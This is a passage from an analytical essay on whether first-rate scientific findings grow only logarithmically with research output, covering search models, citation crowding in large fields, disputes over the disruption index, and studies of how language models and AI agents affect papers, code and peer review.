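If *k* = 10 and the easiest problem takes one researcher-year, 100 researcher-years are enough to solve 24 problems, 1,000 to solve 46, 10,000 to solve 69 and 100,000 to solve 92. When *R* is much smaller than *k* *c*₀, the number of problems solved is about *R*/*c*₀ and grows almost linearly, because the first problems all take about the same time.

Other spreads of cost give the other curves:

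- If costs are spread evenly on an ordinary scale, with *m* problems for each unit of cost from zero upwards, solving everything up to *C* means solving *mC* problems at a total cost of *mC*²/2. The number solved is √(2*mR*), a square root.
- If every problem costs the same amount *c*, the number solved is *R*/*c*, a straight line.

More generally, if the number of problems that cost less than *C* grows as *C* to the power *a*, the number solved grows as *R* to the power *a*/(*a* + 1). When *a* is 1, the number solved grows as the square root of *R*. When *a* is 3, it grows as the three-quarters power, another of Rescher's quality levels. As *a* falls toward zero, the curve approaches a logarithm. If costly problems are even scarcer than in the logarithmic case, the number solved approaches a ceiling.

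Logarithmic growth is therefore the borderline between power-law growth and growth toward a ceiling, and there is no reason to expect a real field to follow it exactly. Cotton-Barratt claims only that it is a good first approximation, which seems right because a logarithm is so hard to tell apart from a very small power.

Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled the opposite extreme, in which researchers divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, with the easiest requiring one unit of effort. The researchers had solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. If they had known how hard each problem was and started with the easiest, they would have solved 49, 80 and 94. Knowing which problems are easy helps most at the start.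 Without that knowledge, returns fall more slowly afterwards because more easy problems are left.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that this slower fall matters much in practice, because it arises partly from the list of problems running out, whereas in most fields research raises more questions than it answers. But those new questions also cast doubt on his main result. If research keeps adding problems and some of them are easy to solve, returns will fall more slowly than the logarithm implies, even when researchers choose perfectly.

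The two models have opposite implications for the dependence claim. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the work that leads to a solution is part of the effort it requires, so a hard problem that takes a thousand papers needs most of them. In the random-draw model, the failed projects contribute nothing to the successful one, though nobody could tell beforehand which project would succeed.

### Drugs, chips and other examples

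Cotton-Barratt's most direct example is medicine. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly steady, so the total has grown linearly, while spending on research has grown exponentially. The logarithmic law predicts this pattern, but he acknowledges that running out of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. The example also has the same main weakness as Rescher's argument from history, which is that a steady count would fit the law whatever caused it.

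His other main example is the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Suppose manufacturers learn in proportion to how much they produce, and each doubling brings one improvement that cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After ten doublings, the cost is about 11 per cent of what it was. The number of improvements grows only as the logarithm of production, but their effects multiply. If production grows exponentially over time, the cost falls exponentially too. Cotton-Barratt uses this to explain Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips.

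On this view, drug research and chip manufacturing follow the same law, but they look different because new drugs add to one another while improvements to chips multiply. Cost data alone cannot confirm this, because the same curve would appear if improvements grew in proportion to production and each one cut the cost by less than the last.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe a related problem: when measuring the returns to research, it may be unclear whether to treat a series such as a program's efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential as the output. They also found that measures of research effort often explain progress no better than a model in which effort has no effect. Data from a single field may therefore be unable to show that more research brings more progress, let alone the shape of the relationship.

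Funders still have to choose a returns curve. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns and cites Cotton-Barratt's model. But in 2021, for money given through the charity evaluator GiveWell, it used a curve on which spending ten times as much does about 4.2 times as much good.

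Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic early in a field's life and worse when few problems remain. Wagner-Döbler's square root for young fields fits the first expectation. Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best, since progress there comes in jumps. This seriously limits the law's use for counting first-rate findings, because the greatest discoveries may be of this kind.

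### Cheaper attempts, better attempts and new problems

A tool that cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth lets scientists make ten times as many attempts on the same budget. If first-rate means above a fixed bar, they will have ten times as many first-rate findings. Under the logarithmic law, they will gain only the fixed number of first-rate findings that every tenfold increase in output adds, and most of those will come from the earlier additional attempts.

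The earlier field has a million papers, 50,000 new ones a year and 25 first-rate findings for each tenfold increase in papers, or about one every two years. If the tool raises output to 500,000 papers a year and holds it there, the field should make about four first-rate findings in the first year. After 18 years it will have 10 million papers and will have made 25 first-rate findings since the tool arrived, but the rate will be back to one every two years. Without the tool, it would have made nine or ten in that time if its total number of papers had kept growing at 5 per cent a year.

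The actual gain could be smaller. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves, whose review of earlier estimates found fairly strong diminishing returns when more research happens at once, possibly because researchers duplicate one another's work. A tool that helps only with easy problems does even less for a mature field, because researchers there have already solved them. A tool that helps most with the hardest problems does more. If it cut a 10,000-hour problem to 100 hours and a 100-hour problem to ten, each tenfold range of hours would contain twice as many problems as before, and each tenfold increase in effort would solve twice as many.

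When the bar for a first-rate finding is high, improving the quality of projects can be worth much more than running more of them. Suppose project quality follows a bell curve and the bar is three standard deviations above the average, so about one project in 740 clears it. Raising the average by one standard deviation produces 17 times as many first-rate findings from the same number of projects. With the bar at five standard deviations, it produces about 110 times as many. This assumes that the tool improves all projects by the same amount. A tool that made bad papers competent without improving the best ones would add no first-rate findings in either case.

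A single improvement in quality produces extra records only temporarily. If each new project is as likely to beat the current best as ten old ones together, the effect is the same as running ten times as many projects. The effect is different if average quality keeps rising, as it does in a model that Wergen describes and that statisticians have studied since the 1980s.

Research of steadily improving quality can be modelled as a lottery for the best result so far, in which each project holds 1 per cent more tickets than the one before. The newest project soon holds about 1 per cent of all the tickets, so its chance of setting a record stops falling, and the number of records grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. We should expect about 15 records after 1,000 projects, about 104 after 10,000 and about 995 after 100,000, compared with 7.5, 9.8 and 12.1 when quality stays the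 same.

But quality has to grow as fast as the number of projects, which is demanding. If the number of tickets per project and the number of projects per year both rise by 5 per cent a year, records come twice as often as they would from the growth in projects alone, but the total number of records still grows only as the logarithm of the number of projects.

Planning can also improve the draws, but its returns may diminish too. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, considers whether spending extra computing on choosing the next experiment, without any new data, can give better than logarithmic returns. Suppose an AI system generates many plans, their quality follows an exponential distribution, and the system always recognises the best one. On average, the best of ten plans is 2.9 times as good as a typical plan, the best of 100 is 5.2 times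 as good, and the best of 1,000 is 7.5 times as good. If the system improves its choices only by considering more plans, the quality of its choices grows logarithmically.

A tool that opens a new set of problems changes the calculation most. In the earlier example with *k* = 10, the first 10,000 researcher-years solved 69 problems. Another 10,000 in the same field would solve only seven more, but in a new field with the same spread of difficulty they would solve another 69. The same is true of records. A single line of research with 100,000 projects should produce about 12 records, whereas 100 separate lines with 1,000 projects each should produce about 749 in total.

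But that comparison makes new fields look better than they are, because the first result in any line of research is automatically its best so far. A hundred of the 749 records are first attempts, and scientists could produce more such records by dividing old subjects into ever smaller ones. New lines of research count as progress only if their problems are worth solving, which neither model measures.

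## What happens to new ideas in large fields

Both search models assume that scientists notice a first-rate result once somebody finds it, but in a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year, they may miss it. First-rate findings could be as common as ever among those papers, while a smaller share of these findings reach enough readers to have any effect. They would then seem rarer only because more of them go unrecognized. The difference matters to research funders because better ways of sorting papers could recover overlooked findings, but would not help if scientists were making fewer first-rate discoveries per paper.

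Chu and Evans (2021) provide the main evidence for this possibility in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They studied 90.6 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations. Their database, the Web of Science, divides research into 241 subjects, and they measured the size of a field by the number of papers published in a subject in one year. They counted only citations from new papers in the same subject.

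### How the list of leading papers settles

As a field grows, its most cited papers take a larger share of the new citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the shares changed as follows:

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations to the top 0.1% | To the top 1% | To the least cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
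| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most cited papers also changes less in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers get as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent get about 17 per cent fewer each year. At that rate, their annual citations would fall to less than a sixth of the original number after ten years.

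A new paper is therefore less likely to reach the top 0.1 per cent of its field, even for a single year, if many others come out at the same time. The few that succeed in large fields also get there faster. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper typically takes nine years, which gives people time to find it in one another's references. In a field with 100,000, it takes less than a year, so papers in large fields rarely rise gradually.

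Larger citation counts alone probably explain some of the stability. If two leading papers in a small field average 12 and 10 citations a year, chance will put the second ahead in about three years out of ten. In a field with a hundred times as many citations, papers in the same positions would average 1,200 and 1,000, and their order would almost never change. The top 50 would therefore become more stable as the field grew, even if readers were as open to new work as before.

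Large fields also tend to be older. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each field with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year. With these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Simply comparing small and large fields gives about 0.25 for each tenfold increase, so the adjustments remove nearly two thirds of the apparent effect of size.

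A field can keep advancing even when its most cited papers stay the same. Chu and Evans point out that the most cited article in molecular biology has been the same every year since 1982. The article, published in 1976, describes how to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists cite it because they still use the method, and molecular biology has clearly advanced since then.

### Too much to read

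Chu and Evans propose two reasons why new ideas might struggle in a large field. One is that readers and referees have too many papers to judge each on its merits, so they make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones. Authors therefore learn to present their work as an extension of something famous, and an idea that doesn't fit with any famous work is less likely to be published or read.

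The other explanation is that new ideas crowd one another out. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall one at a time, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

Crowding can happen even when each paper has as many readers as before. Suppose a field has as many scientists as new papers, and each scientist reads 200 papers a year. The average paper then has 200 readers, however large the field. Those readers are a fifth of a field of 1,000 scientists, but only one in 500 of a field of 100,000. In the larger field, an idea has to pass through many more conversations and reference lists before everyone knows about it, while newer ideas compete with it. If the number of papers grew but the number of scientists didn't, as might happen if language models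 wrote papers, each paper would also have fewer readers.

The best evidence for the first mechanism is that individual scientists change their habits as their field grows. Chu and Evans followed the same authors in electrical engineering and found that when the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 per cent. The share of all citations going to those papers rose by 4.2 points as the field grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year. Changes in individual habits may therefore account for roughly two fifths of the rise, a part that a new generation with different training can't explain.

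Chu and Evans theorise that innovative work becomes harder to recognise as a field grows. Their data fit this theory, but would also fit a decline in the quality of new papers, since well-informed readers who found less worth citing in them would cite the classics more often. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes, though a Physics Today editorial, *It's all too much* (2021), treated the theory as a finding.

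### Papers that displace their sources

To see whether new papers were replacing older ones, Chu and Evans used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. The idea is that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing its sources. The index is

(*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*),

where *A* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, *B* is the number that cite both, and *C* is the number that cite only the sources. The count usually stops after five years. If *A* is seven, *B* is three and *C* is ten, the index is 4/20, or 0.2. It can range from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites the new paper alone.

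The index measures the kind of contribution a paper makes, not its quality. *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a preprint by Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), gives two examples that led to Nobel Prizes. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA has an index of 0.62, because it replaced earlier models. Kohn and Sham's paper on a method for calculating electronic structure has an index of −0.22, because it made the theorems it used more valuable. A count of highly disruptive papers would leave out Kohn and Sham's paper.

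Chu and Evans found that disruptive papers were a smaller share of output in larger fields. Multiplying their estimated shares by the number of papers gives the number of disruptive papers a year:

| Papers a year | Share with index above 0 | Number | Share at or above 0.0256 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

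The cut-off of 0.0256 marks the top 5 per cent of papers in the data. The numbers look much like Rescher's levels of quality. The larger class grows roughly as the 0.7 power of output, close to his three-quarters power. The more select class gains 272 papers from the first tenfold increase in output and 240 from the second, close to the equal gains of logarithmic growth. But these are only three points on fitted curves, and an index of 0.0256 is a very low threshold for a first-rate finding.

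If the share of papers above the cut-off had stayed at 8.8 per cent, a field with 100,000 papers would have had 8,800 above it instead of 600. The index would be the same whether scientists never wrote the other 8,200 or wrote them and nobody noticed.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported a long decline in the average disruption index across 45 million papers. In the preprint, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences between 1945 and 2010. But the number of papers with a very high index remained nearly constant, even though output grew enormously.

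Park and colleagues found that the yearly number of top papers held steady while output grew exponentially. This matches the pattern Rescher described, in which first-rate findings grow with the logarithm of all papers published to date. Chu and Evans's figures instead fit a logarithm of the number of papers published each year. The two results may differ because the studies used different cut-offs for top papers, or because Chu and Evans compared fields of different sizes while Park and colleagues followed science as a whole.

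Park and colleagues also found evidence against the crowding explanation. In their regressions, papers were more disruptive as the stock of earlier papers in a field grew, though patents showed the opposite. They suggested that the problem was how scientists use the literature, since authors increasingly cite older work, their own work and the same few famous papers.

### Missing references

A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the data list no sources that later papers could also cite. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1 in Park and colleagues' data. When they removed these papers, the decline in disruptiveness almost vanished. They also checked the originals of a sample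 of 100 papers with no recorded references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 did have references.

A modest number of such errors can dominate an average. Suppose the true average is always 0.02. If 30 per cent of the entries for 1945 wrongly score 1, the measured average for that year is about 0.31. If only 5 per cent of the entries for 2010 wrongly score 1, the measured average for 2010 is about 0.07. Disruption then seems to have collapsed, although the true average has not changed.

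The errors also cast doubt on the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers has held steady, because each mistaken entry is counted as maximally disruptive. If the early counts included many mistaken entries and the later ones few, the true number must have risen, and the resemblance to Rescher's law would be due to errors in the records.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' sample was full of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, and included *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Such items cite nothing, and their share of the sample fell from 40 per cent in 1945 to 8 per cent in 2010. The Web of Science, the source of Park and colleagues' data, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, and properly recorded the references of 45 of them. When Park and colleagues adjusted their own data for papers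 without references, using the critics' statistical method, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

That is about a fifth of the unadjusted falls in the social and physical sciences. The comparison is rough, because the adjusted figure covers all fields and also allows for other changes, but it suggests that each side is partly right. Most of the original decline probably did not reflect a change in science, but some decline remains after the adjustment.

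Park and colleagues call the remainder large because it is about equal to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But that gap is less than 5 per cent of the length of the scale, while the two Nobel-winning papers on DNA and electrons are 0.84 apart, so the index picks out first-rate work poorly.

*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on the same day, 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title to claim only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still said in a press release that almost the entire decline disappears, but added that this doesn't make science more groundbreaking than before. INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, said the decline remains large under the critics' own methods. The Economist considered the matter unsettled and reported that the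 two sides still disagreed about whether the critics had correctly reconstructed the Web of Science data.

### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, longer reference lists would distort the index. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* cited seven works in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As reference lists grow, more papers cite a given paper's sources without citing the paper itself. In the earlier example, raising *C* from ten to 30 halves the index from 0.2 to 0.1, although the same ten papers cite the new one in the same way. Longer lists also make it more likely that an author who cites the new paper will cite one of its sources too.

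A drift of disruption scores towards zero could by itself produce Rescher's pattern. Even if highly disruptive papers remained a constant share of growing output, a shrinking fraction of them would score above a fixed threshold, so the number that did could stay flat. The drift could also explain part of what Chu and Evans found, since fields have usually been larger in years when reference lists were longer.

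Petersen and colleagues allowed for longer reference lists in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found almost no trend in disruptiveness, with a slight rise after 2005. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that the steepest decline came before 1990 and that leaving out papers with fewer than ten references may have removed disruptive work. The first objection is stronger, because a flat trend since 1995 is compatible with an earlier decline. The flat trend does, however, make that decline a poor guide to the effects of recent growth in output.

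Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, collected 105 studies of the trend, most of which report a decline. Many of these studies use versions of the same index and could share its faults, so the total is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies that don't rely on citations are more useful, although some concern car models, Japanese woodblock prints or Brazilian forró music, which are very different from physics. In a study closer to physics, Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of American patents and found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

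Text has an advantage here because inventors write a patent before anyone can overlook it. If the content has become less novel, inattentive readers can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues report in their preprint a similar change in the titles of papers, where verbs such as "produce" and "make" gave way to "improve" and "enhance". But if Chu and Evans are right that authors tie their work to famous papers to get past referees, some of the change is only in how scientists describe what they found.

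### What a high score means

Other critics doubt that the index measures innovation at all. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed the data behind a *Science* article by Cui and colleagues and found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries. In Iraq, 57.5 per cent of articles scored above zero, compared with 26.9 per cent in China. Countries that publish little tend to score higher, as small fields do in the work of Chu and Evans. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the scores reflect citing habits, such as a preference for local references over international ones, and the same could be true of small fields.

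A paper can also displace its sources just by summarising them. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes an article by Newig and colleagues, who point out that later authors can cite a good review instead of the studies it covers. The index counts this as disruption, even though the review makes the earlier findings easier to use rather than obsolete. Newig and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured how often it happens.

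### Telling discovery from recognition

A paper is cited only after somebody notices it, so any measure based on citations mixes discovery with recognition. Separating the two requires holding one fixed while the other varies.

Publishing delays could help test whether crowding reduces citations. Suppose a journal accepts 200 papers at once and, because of a backlog, prints half in a quiet month and half in a month when rival journals publish several special issues. If the second half gets fewer citations, the quality of the papers can't be the reason. This would show that crowding has an effect. But the volume of papers varies far less from month to month than between small and large fields, so extrapolating from months to fields would be risky.

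Specialists could also judge a random sample of papers from years when their field was small and years when it was large, without seeing names, journals or citation counts. If the share they considered first-rate was the same in both periods but the share with many citations had fallen, the decline would come from the field recognizing less of its first-rate work. If both shares had fallen, at least some of the decline would come from fewer first-rate findings per paper. The judges would have to allow for hindsight, since an old result that is now in every textbook looks obvious. They also could not set the bar very high, because if one paper in 1,000 is first-rate, they would have to read 20,000 papers to find about 20.

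Rediscoveries may be the most practical thing to count. If a field overlooks good findings, other scientists should make some of them again years later without knowing about the first paper, as botanists did in 1900 with the laws of heredity Gregor Mendel had published in 1866. As a field grows, late rediscoveries should make up a growing share of its first-rate findings if recognition is failing, but not if scientists are simply making fewer discoveries per paper. Discoveries that two groups make in the same year wouldn't count, because they show only that both were working on the same problem. The count would still be too low, because some overlooked findings are never rediscovered.

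## Papers written with language models

Large language models have made papers quicker to write since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. If new findings are already hard to notice in a large field, this may make them even harder to notice. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the first large measurements of how these models affect output. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

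"Scientific production in the era of large language models" compares scientists' output before and after they began writing with a language model. To recognise such papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its choice of words with the originals. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first abstract that showed the model's pattern, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after that date. Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN.

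These figures may be too high. Scientists post more abstracts in productive spells, which gives the pattern more chances to appear, so the recorded date of adoption will tend to fall in such a spell even if the tool doesn't raise output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. But the increase was largest among scientists who probably find writing in English hardest. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 per cent more papers on arXiv and 89 per cent more on each of the other two sites. The increase for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries ranged from 24 to 46 per cent. The dating problem alone would not obviously produce that difference, so help with writing is probably part of the cause.

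Nobody has yet counted the first-rate findings among the extra papers, and a count now would not show which curve they follow. If the earlier field, with a million papers and 50,000 new ones a year, raised its output by 36 per cent, it would publish 68,000 a year. Provided the laws apply to the total number of papers accumulated, the proportional, square-root and logarithmic curves would all predict about 35 per cent more first-rate findings in the first year, because another 18,000 papers hardly change a total of a million. The predictions will differ clearly only after output has stayed high long enough to multiply that total. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists 2,980,812 papers received by March 2026, so the next tenfold increase will take another 27 million.

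### Polished prose and weak papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked for a change in quality. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a sign of merit. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published than those with simpler prose when written without a language model, but less likely when written with one. Referees' scores showed the same reversal for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

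The reversal shows only that good prose no longer indicates a good paper, not that the average paper got worse. An editor who knew which authors had used a language model could still use the prose as evidence, by counting complexity against those authors. For an editor who didn't know, the two relationships would partly cancel out. Publication is also a low threshold for merit, and it takes time. A preprint posted in early 2024 had only a few months to get into a journal before the data ended.

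Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on an author's name and university. That would disadvantage the scientists whom language models have helped most. It would also make first-rate papers by unknown authors harder to find, even if there were more such papers.

### The range of topics

In a larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to pick out papers that used AI as a research tool, and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the AI methods were conventional machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images. Language models appear only in the last few years of the data.

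Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so most of their advantage in citations came from publishing more papers.

Much of the gap in output could be due to how users were identified. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as a user, and prolific scientists are more likely to have done so. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with three papers would have a 2 per cent chance of having written one, and a scientist with 30 would have a 20 per cent chance. Users would then be much more prolific than everyone else even if AI did nothing for them. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but those who published more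 later would still have been more likely to count as users.

Teams using AI were also smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89. This bears on the Cole brothers' argument that ordinary scientists do necessary work but are replaceable. If software now does some of that work, first-rate science may still depend on the work but need fewer people to do it. However, the projects that suit AI may be ones that would have needed fewer people anyway.

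Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI batches, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of some two hundred subfields. The main reason seems to be that topics with plenty of data attracted more AI work. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, and some pairs that did not cite each other were nearly identical in subject.

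That matters if research is a search, because two teams that unknowingly do the same project have made only one draw. But the result doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics, since it compares batches of papers, and AI papers are under 1 per cent of the total. If AI users write these papers on top of the ones they would have written anyway, the total range of topics can only grow. It shrinks only if they abandon other subjects for those with more data.

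Language models may widen what scientists read. After adopting one, authors in the preprint study were 12 per cent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern when Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open more books, newer papers and papers with fewer citations. These changes are small, but they are the opposite of what Chu and Evans found in large fields, where authors tend to cite the most famous papers.

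The two studies need not conflict, since researchers can read more widely while working on a narrower set of problems. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses a third dataset, about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, to look for a loss of variety within disciplines since 2022. Its title suggests that any change has so far been modest.

### More submissions and a constant acceptance rate

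Machine learning conferences have grown faster than the preprint sites. *Record-Breaking Submissions*, a forum post by a user called root, lists 4,955 submissions to ICLR in 2023, 11,672 in 2025 and 19,797 for 2026. Language models can't be the whole explanation, because the field itself has boomed. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore left core AI research out of their estimates of output.

The number of accepted papers has grown with submissions. ICLR accepted between 31 and 32 per cent of submissions each year from 2023 to 2025, and accepted papers rose from 1,575 to 3,704. NeurIPS, another large conference in the field, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) describes this rate of 24.5 per cent as in line with earlier years.

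Like Nobel Prizes, conference acceptances can't show how the number of good papers grows with total output. If a conference always accepts about a third of its submissions, counting accepted papers as good ones will make good work appear to grow in proportion to output, whatever people submit.

Some papers written by AI systems have passed peer review. In 2025, three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi, with some human help in preparing the manuscript, had a paper accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

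In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to discount acceptances of papers written with language models. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by another committee. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and report only the successes. If each poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

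### Giving an AI agent the whole question

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked researchers who had worked on the paper to grade the agent's version as if reviewing it for a conference. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for computing.

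Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the trouble came from poor judgement. The agents began with ideas much like the original researchers', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

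The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Their objections are still credible, since the automated reviewers shared many of them. The small number of cases is a bigger limitation, because an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both tests a quarter of the time. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, and the results could be quite different.

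NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, so its standard is far below first-rate. Agents that fall short of it would add to total output but not to the number of first-rate findings, unless people could use what they produced. The reviewers found a few small results interesting. In one, an agent trained a model on the style of harmful answers without the harmful content, and the model did not misbehave more widely. The Ortega hypothesis says that major advances rest on small results like this. But these results matter only if somebody finds them in papers that the graders called dense and hard to follow.

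### More code than software

Programmers have used AI tools for longer than most scientists have, and their work leaves better records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers made by 40 per cent. The increase was 140 per cent with the addition of agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own.

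The gains were much smaller for finished products. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. App stores received moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shortfall by the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and checking it. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. Suppose that output depends equally on the two and follows the standard formula for that elasticity,

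(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, raises output by 24 per cent. Raising it to 10 gives 26 per cent, and no further increase gives more than that. For as long as human effort stays the same, this is harsher than Rescher's logarithm.

The same could happen in science if AI speeds up writing and analysis but people still have to choose the problems and judge the results. Flat app use is weaker evidence, because people have only so many hours a day for their phones. A better app mostly takes time from another one, so total use would hardly rise even if the new apps were excellent.

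### Could AI slow science down?

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it could. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Both later worked on the test of AI agents with Kirgis.

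Rescher's law predicts steady progress when the number of papers grows exponentially, and under it extra papers never do any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have to argue further that overproduction itself slows discovery. Their main reasons are the crowding that Chu and Evans described and career incentives that reward many safe papers over one risky one. They think AI will make both worse.

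They also expect AI to spread errors. They cite reviews that found mistakes in more than 600 papers using machine learning, across 30 fields, and no clinically useful tool in over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI. They worry that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory, as happened when astronomers added circles to the model in which the planets go round the Earth.

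Their last concern is understanding. The mathematician William Thurston recalled that after he proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, other mathematicians left the subject, although many interesting questions remained. His proofs were hard to follow, and there was little credit left to win. An AI system that solved a field's famous problems could drive researchers away in the same way, which would reduce later discoveries.

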